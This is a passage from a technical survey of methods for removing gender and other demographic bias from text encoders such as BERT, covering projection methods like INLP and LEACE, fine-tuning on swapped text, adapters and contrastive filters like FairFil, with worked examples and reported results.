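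One round of projection is rarely enough, because the classifier relies most on the clearest evidence, and removing its direction leaves weaker evidence in place. Suppose two groups of equal size, men and women, have average vectors of (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each group, the two numbers vary independently and follow normal distributions, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 1. The second number separates the groups more reliably, so the best linear classifier, w = (1, 4), gives it four times the weight. Projecting the vectors onto the nullspace of w moves the averages to (0.71, −0.18) and (−0.71, 0.18). These still differ, so a second classifier can separate the groups, but a second round of projection would delete the only dimension left.

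Real vectors have more dimensions to lose, but the losses accumulate over many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds on word vectors and 300 on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors for the biographies in Bias-in-Bios. On the biographies, the RMS gap between men and women fell from 18.4 points to 9.5, and accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Much of this deletion may be unnecessary. In the two-dimensional example, removing the single direction (1, 1), along which the group averages differ, moves both averages to (0, 0) and keeps one dimension. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues tried this on word vectors in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). A single projection protected about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

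### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict a person's group better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average vector. This is why one projection can be enough.

The "if" half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. Groups with the same average vector therefore have the same average score. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing each group's scores with their average never increases the expected loss. The classifier can therefore do no better than giving everyone that same average score, which is a constant guess.

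Many edits make the averages equal, including one that turns every vector into zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. For two groups whose averages differ by *d*, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)] d,

where μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Every vector moves parallel to *d*, and the fraction determines how far. If all the numbers varied equally and independently, LEACE would subtract the ordinary projection onto *d*, as SentenceDebias does with its own direction, except that LEACE measures from the overall average.

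In the example above, LEACE subtracts (x₁ + 4x₂)/5 from both numbers, for a mean squared change of 3.6. An ordinary projection subtracts (x₁ + x₂)/2, for a mean squared change of 4.5. Both make the averages equal, but LEACE changes the vectors less because it gives the noisy first number less weight.

The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the averages, and it covers training losses, not every possible decision rule. Suppose that, after erasure, two men have the values −2 and 2 in one dimension and two women have −1 and 1. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing about gender from these values. But a rule that labels everyone above 1.5 a man gets three of the four right, and a non-linear rule based on distance from zero gets all four right.

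Belrose and colleagues also tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for the Bias-in-Bios biographies. Accuracy at predicting occupations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the RMS gap fell from 19.8 points to 8.4. But the gap rose to 15.8 points when they refitted the occupation classifier to the edited vectors. Developers normally train their classifiers on the vectors they intend to use, so 15.8 points is the more realistic figure.

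A likely reason for the rebound is that the RMS gap compares men and women within each occupation, whereas LEACE equalises their averages across the whole dataset. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that these aims conflict whenever the group and the task are associated. Suppose three quarters of the men in a dataset are surgeons and the rest are nurses, with the proportions reversed for women. If a linear score averages 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, regardless of gender, men average 0.75 and women 0.25. An eraser can equalise these averages only by removing the difference between surgeons and nurses or by giving men and women in the same occupation different scores.

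*Erasing the Wrong Thing* used face photographs and chest X-rays in its experiments, but its proof also applies to text vectors. The paper's remedy is a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each task category. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem in 2020. For the biographies, they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single randomly chosen occupation, because they had noticed that gender might be unrecoverable in the dataset as a whole but still recoverable among nurses.

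### The objection that projection only hides bias

Gonen and Goldberg made the main objection to this family of methods in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), before SentenceDebias and INLP existed. They examined two sets of debiased word vectors, one from the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues and the other from a 2018 method by Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues trained new vectors so that most gender information collected in one coordinate, which users could drop.

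For each set, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards "he" and the 500 most towards "she", leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They used an algorithm to sort the 1,000 words into two clusters without access to the gender labels. They also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested whether it could identify the original lean of 4,000 others. Guessing would score about 50% on either test.

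| Test | Bolukbasi method, before | After | Zhao method, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier identifies original lean | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Deleting a direction changes a word's distance from "he" and "she" but barely affects its distance from most other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A recruitment classifier trained on biased past decisions could therefore penalise all these words without using the deleted direction.

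The experiment does not show that all the remaining clustering reflects stereotypes. The words with the strongest female lean included "bra" and "breastfeeding", those with the strongest male lean included "rookie" and "training camp", and useful vectors should separate clothing from sport. Ravfogel and colleagues make a similar point about "chemist", which may have male-leaning neighbours because it is close to other scientific words. But a classifier can exploit a cluster whether or not it is legitimate, so the experiment still refutes any claim that these methods make gender unrecoverable.

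### How far later methods answer the objection

INLP answers part of the objection. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the tests on another set of word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, and the clusters no longer corresponded to gender. The type of non-linear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used also did no better than chance. However, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, so the failure of one non-linear classifier is poor evidence that the information is gone. The correlation between a profession's original gender bias and that of its neighbours also fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

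LEACE does not protect against non-linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method could stop all such classifiers from recovering the group without damaging the vectors, unless its designers knew in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the vectors could encode the group in a form as hard to decode as an encrypted message.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much LEACE leaves behind, although in 13 models that mainly write text. They erased gender and two concepts unrelated to demographics, then trained a new neural network to recover each one. On average, these networks were about 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the larger class. When they also removed the main differences in how widely the two classes' vectors spread, the advantage fell to about nine points. Much of what LEACE left was therefore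 a difference in spread, as in the example with −2, 2, −1 and 1, where the averages are equal. Their full method then repeatedly trains neural networks and adjusts the vectors to make the concept harder for them to recover. It reduced the advantage to roughly zero in most cases, with a loss of at most three points on the information they wanted to keep. They caution that this result depends on the type of network used for the test.

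A more ambitious approach matches the groups' whole distributions. If men's and women's vectors are distributed identically, no classifier can distinguish them. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) train a projection to bring the two distributions as close together as possible. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the group information but also more of the other information in the vectors.

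*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports a much better trade-off on BERT. The method trains one small network to convert BERT's vector into a new one, and another to reconstruct the original from the new vector and a gender label. Since the label supplies the gender, the new vector does not need to contain it, and a penalty for statistical dependence on gender trains the first network to leave it out. On Bias-in-Bios, classifiers trained on the new vectors recovered gender with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, and occupation with about 74%. At the same level of gender recovery, the strongest earlier method allowed only about 61% accuracy on occupation, even though it used occupation labels during erasure.

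Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and complete independence from gender would together remove all gender information and preserve everything else. Training only approximates these conditions. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the vector, which is untrue of biographies because occupation is evidence of gender. They state that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

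*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) still describes general non-linear erasure as an open challenge, and its method illustrates one reason why. The method transforms each group differently so that the groups' distributions match. To choose the transformation for a new vector, it must first predict the vector's group, and every wrong prediction leaves some group information behind.

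## Fine-tuning the encoder to weaken stereotyped associations

Unlike projection, fine-tuning changes the encoder's parameters, so the encoder itself produces different vectors. It can alter every layer and make non-linear changes, but it can also overwrite useful knowledge. The main choices are which text to train on, which errors to penalise and how many parameters to change.

### Training on swapped text

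Counterfactual data augmentation is ordinary masked-word training on a corpus in which every sentence that contains a group word appears alongside its swapped copy.

Balancing the text changes which predictions minimise the encoder's error. Suppose a corpus contains "she is a nurse" 90 times and "he is a nurse" 10 times. When the pronoun is hidden, the best prediction gives "she" a probability of 90%. Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped brings both sentences to 100 occurrences, and the best probability becomes 50%. "Nurse" no longer helps to predict the pronoun, so training on the balanced text weakens the association.

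Swapping also keeps the explicit gender information in a sentence, which SentenceDebias removes. The program swaps all the group words in a sentence together, so "The woman said she was tired" becomes "The man said he was tired", and the noun still predicts the pronoun in both versions.

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of the method. The one-sided version continues training an existing encoder on only the swapped copies. It shifted the bias measures further than the other version but sometimes reversed the correlation between gender and occupation. This may be because the copies reverse the imbalance in the original text. In the nurse example, they contain "he is a nurse" 90 times and "she is a nurse" 10 times, so "he" becomes the best prediction.

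For their main results, Webster and colleagues trained the larger BERT from scratch on the two-sided version, which includes the originals. This took 36 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI processors. Meade and colleagues instead continued training an existing encoder on augmented Wikipedia sentences, which takes less computation and makes it possible to debias a model that someone else has trained.

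### Raising dropout

Webster and colleagues also tested increasing dropout, which needs no word list. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, normally to keep the model from memorising its training data. BERT's default rate is 10%, both for the attention weights, which control how much each token's vector takes from the others, and for the values passed between layers. The researchers raised these rates to 15% and 20% and continued training on ordinary Wikipedia text for 100,000 steps, which took three and a half hours.

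They hypothesized that word associations depend on attention, so interrupting attention at random with dropout makes it harder for the encoder to rely on them. But dropout does not distinguish a stereotyped association, such as "nurse" with "she", from one that is part of a word's meaning, such as "queen" with "she". *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) also cautions that dropout may prevent a model from learning desirable associations.

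The table below gives the results for the larger BERT. In the pronoun and similarity tests, the score is the correlation between the system's gender preference for an occupation and the share of women in that occupation in US statistics. The blank-filling tests put a gendered noun or a name into sentences such as "… studied [blank] at college". Their score is the average number of the encoder's top three answers per sentence that differ significantly by gender. Zero is ideal for all four bias measures.

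| Measure | Public BERT | More dropout | Swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun test, correlation | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Similarity test, correlation | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Gendered answers, nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Gendered answers, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Performance on pronoun task | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Performance on similarity task | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Training on swapped text preserved performance better, but it barely reduced bias associated with names, because the word list contained no names. Dropout reduced both kinds of gendered answer. The comparison is not entirely even, since one encoder was trained from scratch and the other started from the public model. Neither method reduced the relationship between gender and errors on Bias-in-Bios, although Webster and colleagues caution that some of the dataset's occupation labels are wrong.

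The results for ALBERT were less consistent. Its developers had switched dropout off. Restoring it at 5% cut the pronoun correlation from 0.50 to 0.21, and swapped text cut it to 0.12. But the number of gendered answers the encoder predicted for names rose from 3.1 to 3.9 with dropout and to 3.7 with swapped text, so a developer who looked only at these predictions would have concluded that both methods had failed.

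In a further experiment, swapping had some effect on words outside the list, but much less than on listed ones. Webster and colleagues replaced only names beginning with A to M, choosing the gender of each replacement at random. The number of gendered answers fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for those names, and from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z.

Webster and colleagues also froze part of each encoder before training it to rate sentence similarity. With most layers frozen, the dropout encoder's accuracy fell well below that of the public model, while the swapped-text encoder's did not. They infer that dropout had removed some useful features. Full fine-tuning can partly restore such features, so the loss matters most to developers who use an encoder's vectors without further training.

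### Context-Debias: penalising the association directly

Swapped text weakens stereotypes indirectly, through the words the encoder has to predict. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, put the aim into the training goal itself. Their method, which later papers call Context-Debias, minimises

L = 0.2 × L(bias) + 0.8 × L(keep).

The bias term for layer *i* is

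L(bias) = Σ [v(a) · E(t, x)]², summed over every stereotype word *t*, every sentence *x* that contains it, and every group word *a*.

Here E(t, x) is the layer's vector for the stereotype word in that sentence, and v(a) is its average vector for the group word over many sentences. The product is zero when the two vectors are at right angles, so training pushes "nurse" towards a right angle with "she", "he" and the other group words. The second term limits the damage:

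L(keep) = Σ ‖E(w, x) − E_old(w, x)‖², summed over all layers and over every word *w* in the sentences that contain group words.

E_old is the vector from the original encoder. Training penalises any movement away from it, so "she" and "he" should keep their meanings while the stereotype words move. Kaneko and Bollegala chose the weights 0.2 and 0.8 by trying values in steps of 0.1 and comparing the results on one of the SEAT tests. They took their sentences from news commentary: 11,023 with female words, 42,489 with male words and 34,148 with stereotype words.

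The bias term can penalise a word even when it is gender-neutral. Suppose "he" is (1, 1), "she" is (−1, 1) and "nurse" is (−0.5, 1), where the first number represents gender and the second represents being a person. The dot products of "nurse" with "he" and "she" are 0.5 and 1.5, so the term, which sums their squares, is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. Moving "nurse" to (0, 1) makes it equally close to both words, but the term is still 1 + 1 = 2. It reaches zero only if the second number also becomes 0, which removes the harmless information that a nurse is a person. The term that preserves old vectors does little to protect this information directly, because it covers only the sentences collected for group words. Penalising the dot product of "nurse" with v(he) − v(she) instead would target only the gender difference.

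Kaneko and Bollegala tried the bias term on the first layer, the last layer and all layers. They also compared applying it to the stereotype word alone with applying it to every token in the sentence. The table shows BERT's average absolute effect size over their three SEAT tests and its average task score over five language tasks.

| Layers | Tokens in the bias term | Average effect size | Task score |
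|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | None | 0.68 | 75.8 |
| All | Stereotype word | 0.46 | 74.9 |
| All | Whole sentence | 0.53 | 69.9 |
| First | Stereotype word | 0.69 | 75.0 |
| First | Whole sentence | 0.74 | 74.3 |
| Last | Stereotype word | 0.89 | 75.2 |
| Last | Whole sentence | 1.21 | 75.6 |

Applying the penalty term to the stereotype word in all layers worked best. According to Kaneko and Bollegala, this is because encoders learn bias in every layer and because a penalty on one word corrects it more directly than a penalty spread over the sentence. Changing only the last layer made the average worse, partly because it reversed the association for mathematics and the arts, where the effect size went from 0.18 to −1.18.

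The best version worked better on some encoders than on others. Kaneko and Bollegala also ran a control in which they drew the "group words" and "stereotype words" at random from the two lists combined. The table shows effect sizes averaged in the same way as before.

| Encoder | Effect size: original | Context-Debias | Random lists | Task score: original | Context-Debias | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
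| BERT | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 80.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT showed the largest reductions in bias but also lost about 12 points on the tasks. RoBERTa's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell from 93.8% to 78.1%. The random lists did similar damage, so the fine-tuning procedure probably caused it, rather than the loss of gender information. The damage also makes the low effect sizes hard to interpret.

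For BERT, the random lists achieved about three quarters of the reduction in effect size that the proper lists did. They also achieved most of the gain on Bias-NLI, where the average probability of the correct answer, "neutral", rose from 82.3% to 85.8% with the random lists and to 87.8% with the proper ones. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that the choice of words is essential. Their results support this for RoBERTa and ALBERT but only weakly for BERT, the encoder that most later studies use.

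The same training goal can target associations other than the one between gender and occupation. *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) adapts it to warmth and competence, two dimensions that psychologists use to describe stereotypes. It moves words for groups, such as African American names, to right angles with both dimensions, rather than moving occupations away from group words.

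### Training a small share of the parameters

All these methods update the whole encoder, which takes a lot of memory and risks erasing what the encoder learned in pre-training. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, avoided both problems with adapters, which are small networks inserted into a frozen encoder. Their method, ADELE, adds one adapter to each layer:

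Adapter(h, r) = U · g(D · h) + r.

The matrix *D* compresses the layer's 768-number vector *h* to 48 numbers, *g* is a non-linear function, and *U* expands the result back to 768 numbers. The adapter then adds *r*, an earlier version of the same vector, so it only has to learn a correction. The matrices contain 2 × 768 × 48 numbers per layer, or about 885,000 over BERT's 12 layers, which is less than 1% of BERT's parameters.

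Lauscher and colleagues trained the adapters on swapped text, using 193 word pairs and 105 million sentences from Wikipedia and books. The original parameters did not change, so removing the adapters restores the original encoder. Lauscher and colleagues also trained adapters on English text inside a multilingual BERT and report that the debiasing carried over to six other languages.

Adapters can also counter what Lauscher and colleagues call fairness forgetting, in which a debiased encoder relearns stereotypes while training for a task. A developer can place a second adapter on top of the debiasing adapter and train only the new one. Lauscher and colleagues report that this preserved the debiasing even after large-scale training on natural language inference. But they compared ADELE on the smaller BERT with Webster and colleagues' debiased versions of the larger one, so encoder size may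 explain some of the differences between the methods.

Because each adapter is separate, developers can train one for each kind of bias and combine them. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023) joins them through an extra layer, and *MAFIA* (2024) does the same with adapters trained on swapped text. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of fairness methods, implements ADELE.

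Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained fewer parameters without adapters by updating only a small portion of a model. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared adapters with two other parameter-efficient methods using the same swapped Wikipedia text. The other two were prefixes, which are trainable vectors that every layer's attention can draw on, and prompts, trainable vectors added only to the input. The table gives their results for gender bias in BERT.

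| Method | Trained parameters | CrowS-Pairs stereotype score | StereoSet stereotype score | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.25 | 60.28 | 84.17 |
| Full fine-tuning | 109,514,298 | 56.11 | 56.43 | 84.22 |
| Adapters | 304,320 | 51.68 | 56.04 | 84.97 |
| Prefixes | 294,912 | 53.59 | 57.82 | 84.75 |
| Prompts | 12,288 | 57.56 | 58.07 | 84.71 |

Adapters matched full fine-tuning on StereoSet and beat it on CrowS-Pairs while training less than 0.3% as many parameters. These adapters are even smaller than ADELE's because they compress each vector to 16 numbers. Their advantage on CrowS-Pairs is somewhat uncertain because the gender set is small and the scores from full fine-tuning varied by about two points between runs. Prompts had far fewer parameters than the other methods, so their weaker result might be due to their size rather than their position in the network.

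Xie and Lukasiewicz also measured how well BERT predicts hidden words in Wikipedia articles. Perplexity (lower is better) fell from 5.17 to 4.93 with adapters and rose to 5.52 with full fine-tuning. The improvement with adapters does not mean that debiasing made BERT better in general, because the extra training text also came from Wikipedia. On tests of BERT's and GPT-2's factual knowledge, the three methods reduced the share of questions with the right answer among the model's top ten by 0 to 6.8%.

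The methods were less effective for race and religion. Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that swapping itself may be the cause. With three religions, a program must choose among several replacements and apply its choice consistently. For example, replacing each word independently could turn "The church stood beside the mosque" into "The synagogue stood beside the synagogue", which loses the contrast. Xie and Lukasiewicz therefore reassign all the religions in a sentence at once, so that no two become the same. They sample two of the five possible new versions of the sentence. The method avoids such duplicates but still requires an equivalent word for each group.

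### Recent work on swapped text

Researchers still use the basic method. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, measured bias in BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT, but debiased only DistilBERT and the two sizes of BERT. The procedure did not suit RoBERTa and ALBERT because they split many of the occupation words and names into fragments.

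Their measure, MALoR, uses 60 occupations and 51 sentence templates, such as "… dreams of being a good engineer":

MALoR = average over occupations of | average over templates of log₂ [P(he) / P(she)] |.

A score of 0 means the two pronouns are equally probable, and a score of 1 means one is typically twice as probable as the other. The researchers continued each encoder's training for 200 passes over roughly 6,500 news sentences, half of which were swapped copies. They trained separate versions for "he" and "she", for "his" and "her", and for names.

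| Encoder | He and she | His and her | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, before | 1.27 | 2.51 | 1.37 |
| Smaller BERT, after | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Larger BERT, before | 1.98 | 2.55 | 1.82 |
| Larger BERT, after | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

In the smaller BERT, the more probable pronoun was about 2.4 times as probable as the other before fine-tuning and about 1.06 times as probable afterwards. These are large reductions from a small amount of text, but Hossain and colleagues selected training sentences that contained the same 60 occupations as the test. They did not report results for other occupations or on an independent bias test, so the reductions may be largely limited to those 60.

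Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, which went from 92.3% to 92.4% for the smaller BERT trained on "he" and "she". This was the only downstream task tested, and it depends little on gender or occupation.

The training text also shows that swapping remains error-prone. One news sentence mentions the US treasury secretary Timothy Geithner and ends with "You should give this guy some tips". The swapped version renames him Cynthia and changes "this guy" to "this feminine".

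In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) try to make such text more natural. Their method, Context-CDA, swaps the group words, then has a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrase each sentence with more context. They argue that crude swaps differ too much from the encoder's original training text, which harms its language modelling.

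A filter then removes the 30% of rewritten sentences with the highest semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty about meaning. A program calculates it by sampling several rephrasings of a sentence, grouping those that imply one another, and measuring how widely the probability spreads across the groups. A high value suggests that the sentence is ambiguous or too difficult for the smaller model to learn from.

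Parihar and colleagues tested two encoders (BERT and DistilBERT) and three models that generate text (GPT-2, T5 and Llama-3.2-1B). The results for BERT are below.

| Training | StereoSet stereotype score | Language modelling score | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| Swapped text | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |

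Context-CDA's main benefit was to language modelling. It lowered BERT's language modelling score by only 1.2 points, compared with 11.5 for plain swapping. The stereotype score improved by just 2.2 points on StereoSet, so most of the preference for stereotypes remained. After fine-tuning on later tasks, Context-CDA reduced bias more than plain swapping on a sentence-similarity test but did about equally well on Bias-in-Bios and natural language inference. The scores are best compared within this study, because its untouched BERT scores 79.87 on language modelling, whereas Li and colleagues and Xie and Lukasiewicz both report 84.17.

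Rewriting also removes the guarantee that each counterfactual pair is balanced, because the rewritten copy can differ from the original in any way. If Llama tends to add "gentle" to sentences about women, the new text will reinforce the association that the swap was meant to break. Filtering by semantic entropy would not remove such sentences, because a stereotyped sentence can be clear.

### RobustDebias: concentrating on the hardest sentences

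Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, change how training weighs its errors instead of swapping words. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss over all sentences, so an encoder can do well overall while doing badly on a small group of them. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

choose the parameters θ that minimise max over groups g of [average loss of θ on group g].

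The groups here are sets of sentences, not women and men. In the simplest version, the sets correspond to kinds of bias, such as gender, race and religion. Equal losses across these sets would not by themselves make "he" and "she" equally probable beside "doctor".

RobustDebias automatically sorts sentences into six groups using an autoencoder, a small network that compresses vectors and then reconstructs them. The autoencoder's training gives more weight to sentences about the rarer kinds of bias. The encoder then learns from the sentences with the largest losses in each group. The sentences come from HolisticBias, a dataset that combines templates with 594 descriptions of people. The encoder has to predict a hidden group word, such as "dads" in a question about middle-aged dads.

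Gandhi and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 157,076 sentences about gender, race and religion. These are the StereoSet results.

| Encoder | Stereotype score: ordinary | RobustDebias | Language modelling score: ordinary | RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.15 | 52.25 | 83.78 | 85.35 |
| RoBERTa | 65.13 | 54.91 | 89.12 | 89.95 |
| DistilBERT | 59.15 | 53.78 | 85.63 | 87.61 |
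| ALBERT | 62.35 | 55.92 | 87.63 | 87.69 |

The stereotype scores of all four encoders moved closer to 50, and the encoders kept their language modelling ability. Most of the gain came from concentrating training on difficult sentences. An earlier version of the technique, which forms its groups without any information about kinds of bias, already lowered BERT's stereotype score to 53.32. A plausible explanation is that the loss is largest when the encoder predicted a different group word, so training concentrates on sentences that contradict its associations.

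Gandhi and colleagues present the method as free of word lists, and a developer does not need to supply pairs such as "he" and "she". But HolisticBias consists of listed descriptions, and its labels for kinds of bias guide the grouping. To extend the method to a new kind of bias, someone would still have to write suitable sentences.

The results also depend heavily on the training text. Under ordinary fine-tuning, ALBERT's religion score on CrowS-Pairs was 59.79 with three kinds of bias in the text and 32.19 when the researchers added three more common ones. The scores varied less with RobustDebias, at 53.24 and 45.79, but the tables do not show how much scores vary between training runs. Gandhi and colleagues did not train the encoders for any later task, so their evidence covers only intrinsic measures.

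## Contrastive objectives that pull counterfactual pairs together

The fine-tuning methods above change the words an encoder predicts or the angles between the vectors of chosen words, while a contrastive objective changes the vectors of whole sentences. It trains the encoder to give "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" similar vectors, and to keep both away from the vectors of sentences with different meanings. To make the pairs, a developer needs a list of words that indicate demographic groups, such as "he" and "she", but doesn't need a list of stereotype words.

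### How the contrastive loss works

Training uses batches of counterfactual pairs. For each sentence, a program compares the sentence's partner with the partners of all the other sentences in the batch. The loss is low when the partner is easy to pick out. Calculating it takes three steps:

1. Measure the similarity between the sentence's vector and each candidate's, usually with the cosine, and divide it by a fixed number τ called the temperature.
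2. Exponentiate the results and divide the partner's by the sum over all candidates, which gives the partner a probability.
3. Take the negative logarithm of that probability.

In one line, with s(i, j) for the similarity between sentence *i* and the partner of sentence *j*:

loss(i) = −log [exp(s(i, i) / τ) / Σ exp(s(i, j) / τ)], summed over all candidates *j*.

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced this loss as InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* and tried it on speech, images and text. If a sentence has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to one other candidate, and the temperature is 1, the partner's probability is e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.1) = 2.46 / (2.46 + 1.11) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. The table compares this case with three others.

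| Similarity to partner | Similarity to the other sentence | Temperature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0000001 |

The third row shows why the other sentences are necessary. If training rewarded only similarity to the partner, the encoder could get a perfect score by mapping every sentence to the same point, a failure known as collapse. When the comparison includes other candidates, collapse makes all *N* candidates equally probable, so the loss is log *N*, no better than guessing.

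In the last row, where the temperature is low, the loss is practically zero even though the partners' similarity is only 0.9. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) gives the derivative of the loss, in which the pull on the partner is proportional to 1 minus its probability. The pull therefore fades once the partner stands out from the other candidates. "He is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" are easy to match in a batch of sentences about football and cooking, so training can stall while a gender difference remains.

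Wang and Isola (2020) proved in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that, for vectors of length 1, the contrastive loss approaches the sum of two parts as the number of negative samples grows. The first is smallest when paired samples have identical vectors, and the second when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere. Pulling pairs together discards whatever differs within them, so the choice of pairs determines what information the encoder discards, while spreading the vectors out preserves other information.

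Most users of the contrastive loss choose pairs for reasons unrelated to bias. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) pairs a sentence with itself under two random dropout patterns, or with a sentence it entails. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* describes pairing a job description with a résumé that advanced in a past hiring process. If recruiters unfairly rejected women, such pairs could teach the encoder the same bias.

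### FairFil: a filter on a frozen encoder

*FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) applied the contrastive loss without changing BERT. It trained a single-layer network, the filter, to convert BERT's sentence vectors into new ones. BERT encodes each sentence and its swapped copy, the filter converts both vectors, and the contrastive loss pulls the two outputs together. The training text was the same 183,060 sentences from five sources used for SentenceDebias.

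In theory, this training could leave gender information in the outputs. Swapping turns every male sentence into a female one and vice versa, so if an output marks a sentence as male, its partner must be female. With eight candidates, four of each gender, knowing the partner's gender would by itself lower the loss from log 8 = 2.08 to log 4 = 1.39. FairFil measures similarity with a small trained network, which could learn that partners have opposite genders. With cosine similarity, gender information would not help in this way, because the score is higher for outputs that point in the same direction.

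The method therefore has a second term, which penalises the filter for revealing the group word. Let *d* be a filtered sentence vector and *w* BERT's vector for a group word in that sentence. Another network, *q*, learns to estimate how probable each *w* is given *d*. The penalty is

leakage = average over i of [log q(wᵢ | dᵢ) − average over j of log q(wⱼ | dᵢ)].

If the filtered vector reveals nothing about the sentence's group word, that word is no more probable than group words from other sentences, and the penalty is zero. The filter is trained to minimise the contrastive loss plus a multiple of this penalty. The penalty only covers gender information that *q* can detect, and a stronger network might find information that *q* misses.

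Cheng and colleagues used SEAT to test the filter on BERT as published and on BERT fine-tuned for three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), and deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). The filter's parameters stayed fixed during fine-tuning.

| Measure | BERT | SentenceDebias | FairFil without leakage penalty | Full FairFil |
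|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect size, as published | 0.354 | 0.256 | 0.179 | 0.150 |
| Average effect size after SST-2 | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.182 |
| Accuracy on SST-2 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| Average effect size after CoLA | 0.181 | 0.217 | 0.141 | 0.120 |
| Score on CoLA | 57.6 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Average effect size after QNLI | 0.365 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.222 |
| Accuracy on QNLI | 91.3 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 90.8 |

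The contrastive term alone halved the average effect size, despite the theoretical loophole. The leakage penalty contributed much less. FairFil lowered accuracy on film reviews by 1.1 points, compared with 3.6 for SentenceDebias, and Cheng and colleagues report that it kept an advantage when trained on only a fifth of a smaller corpus.

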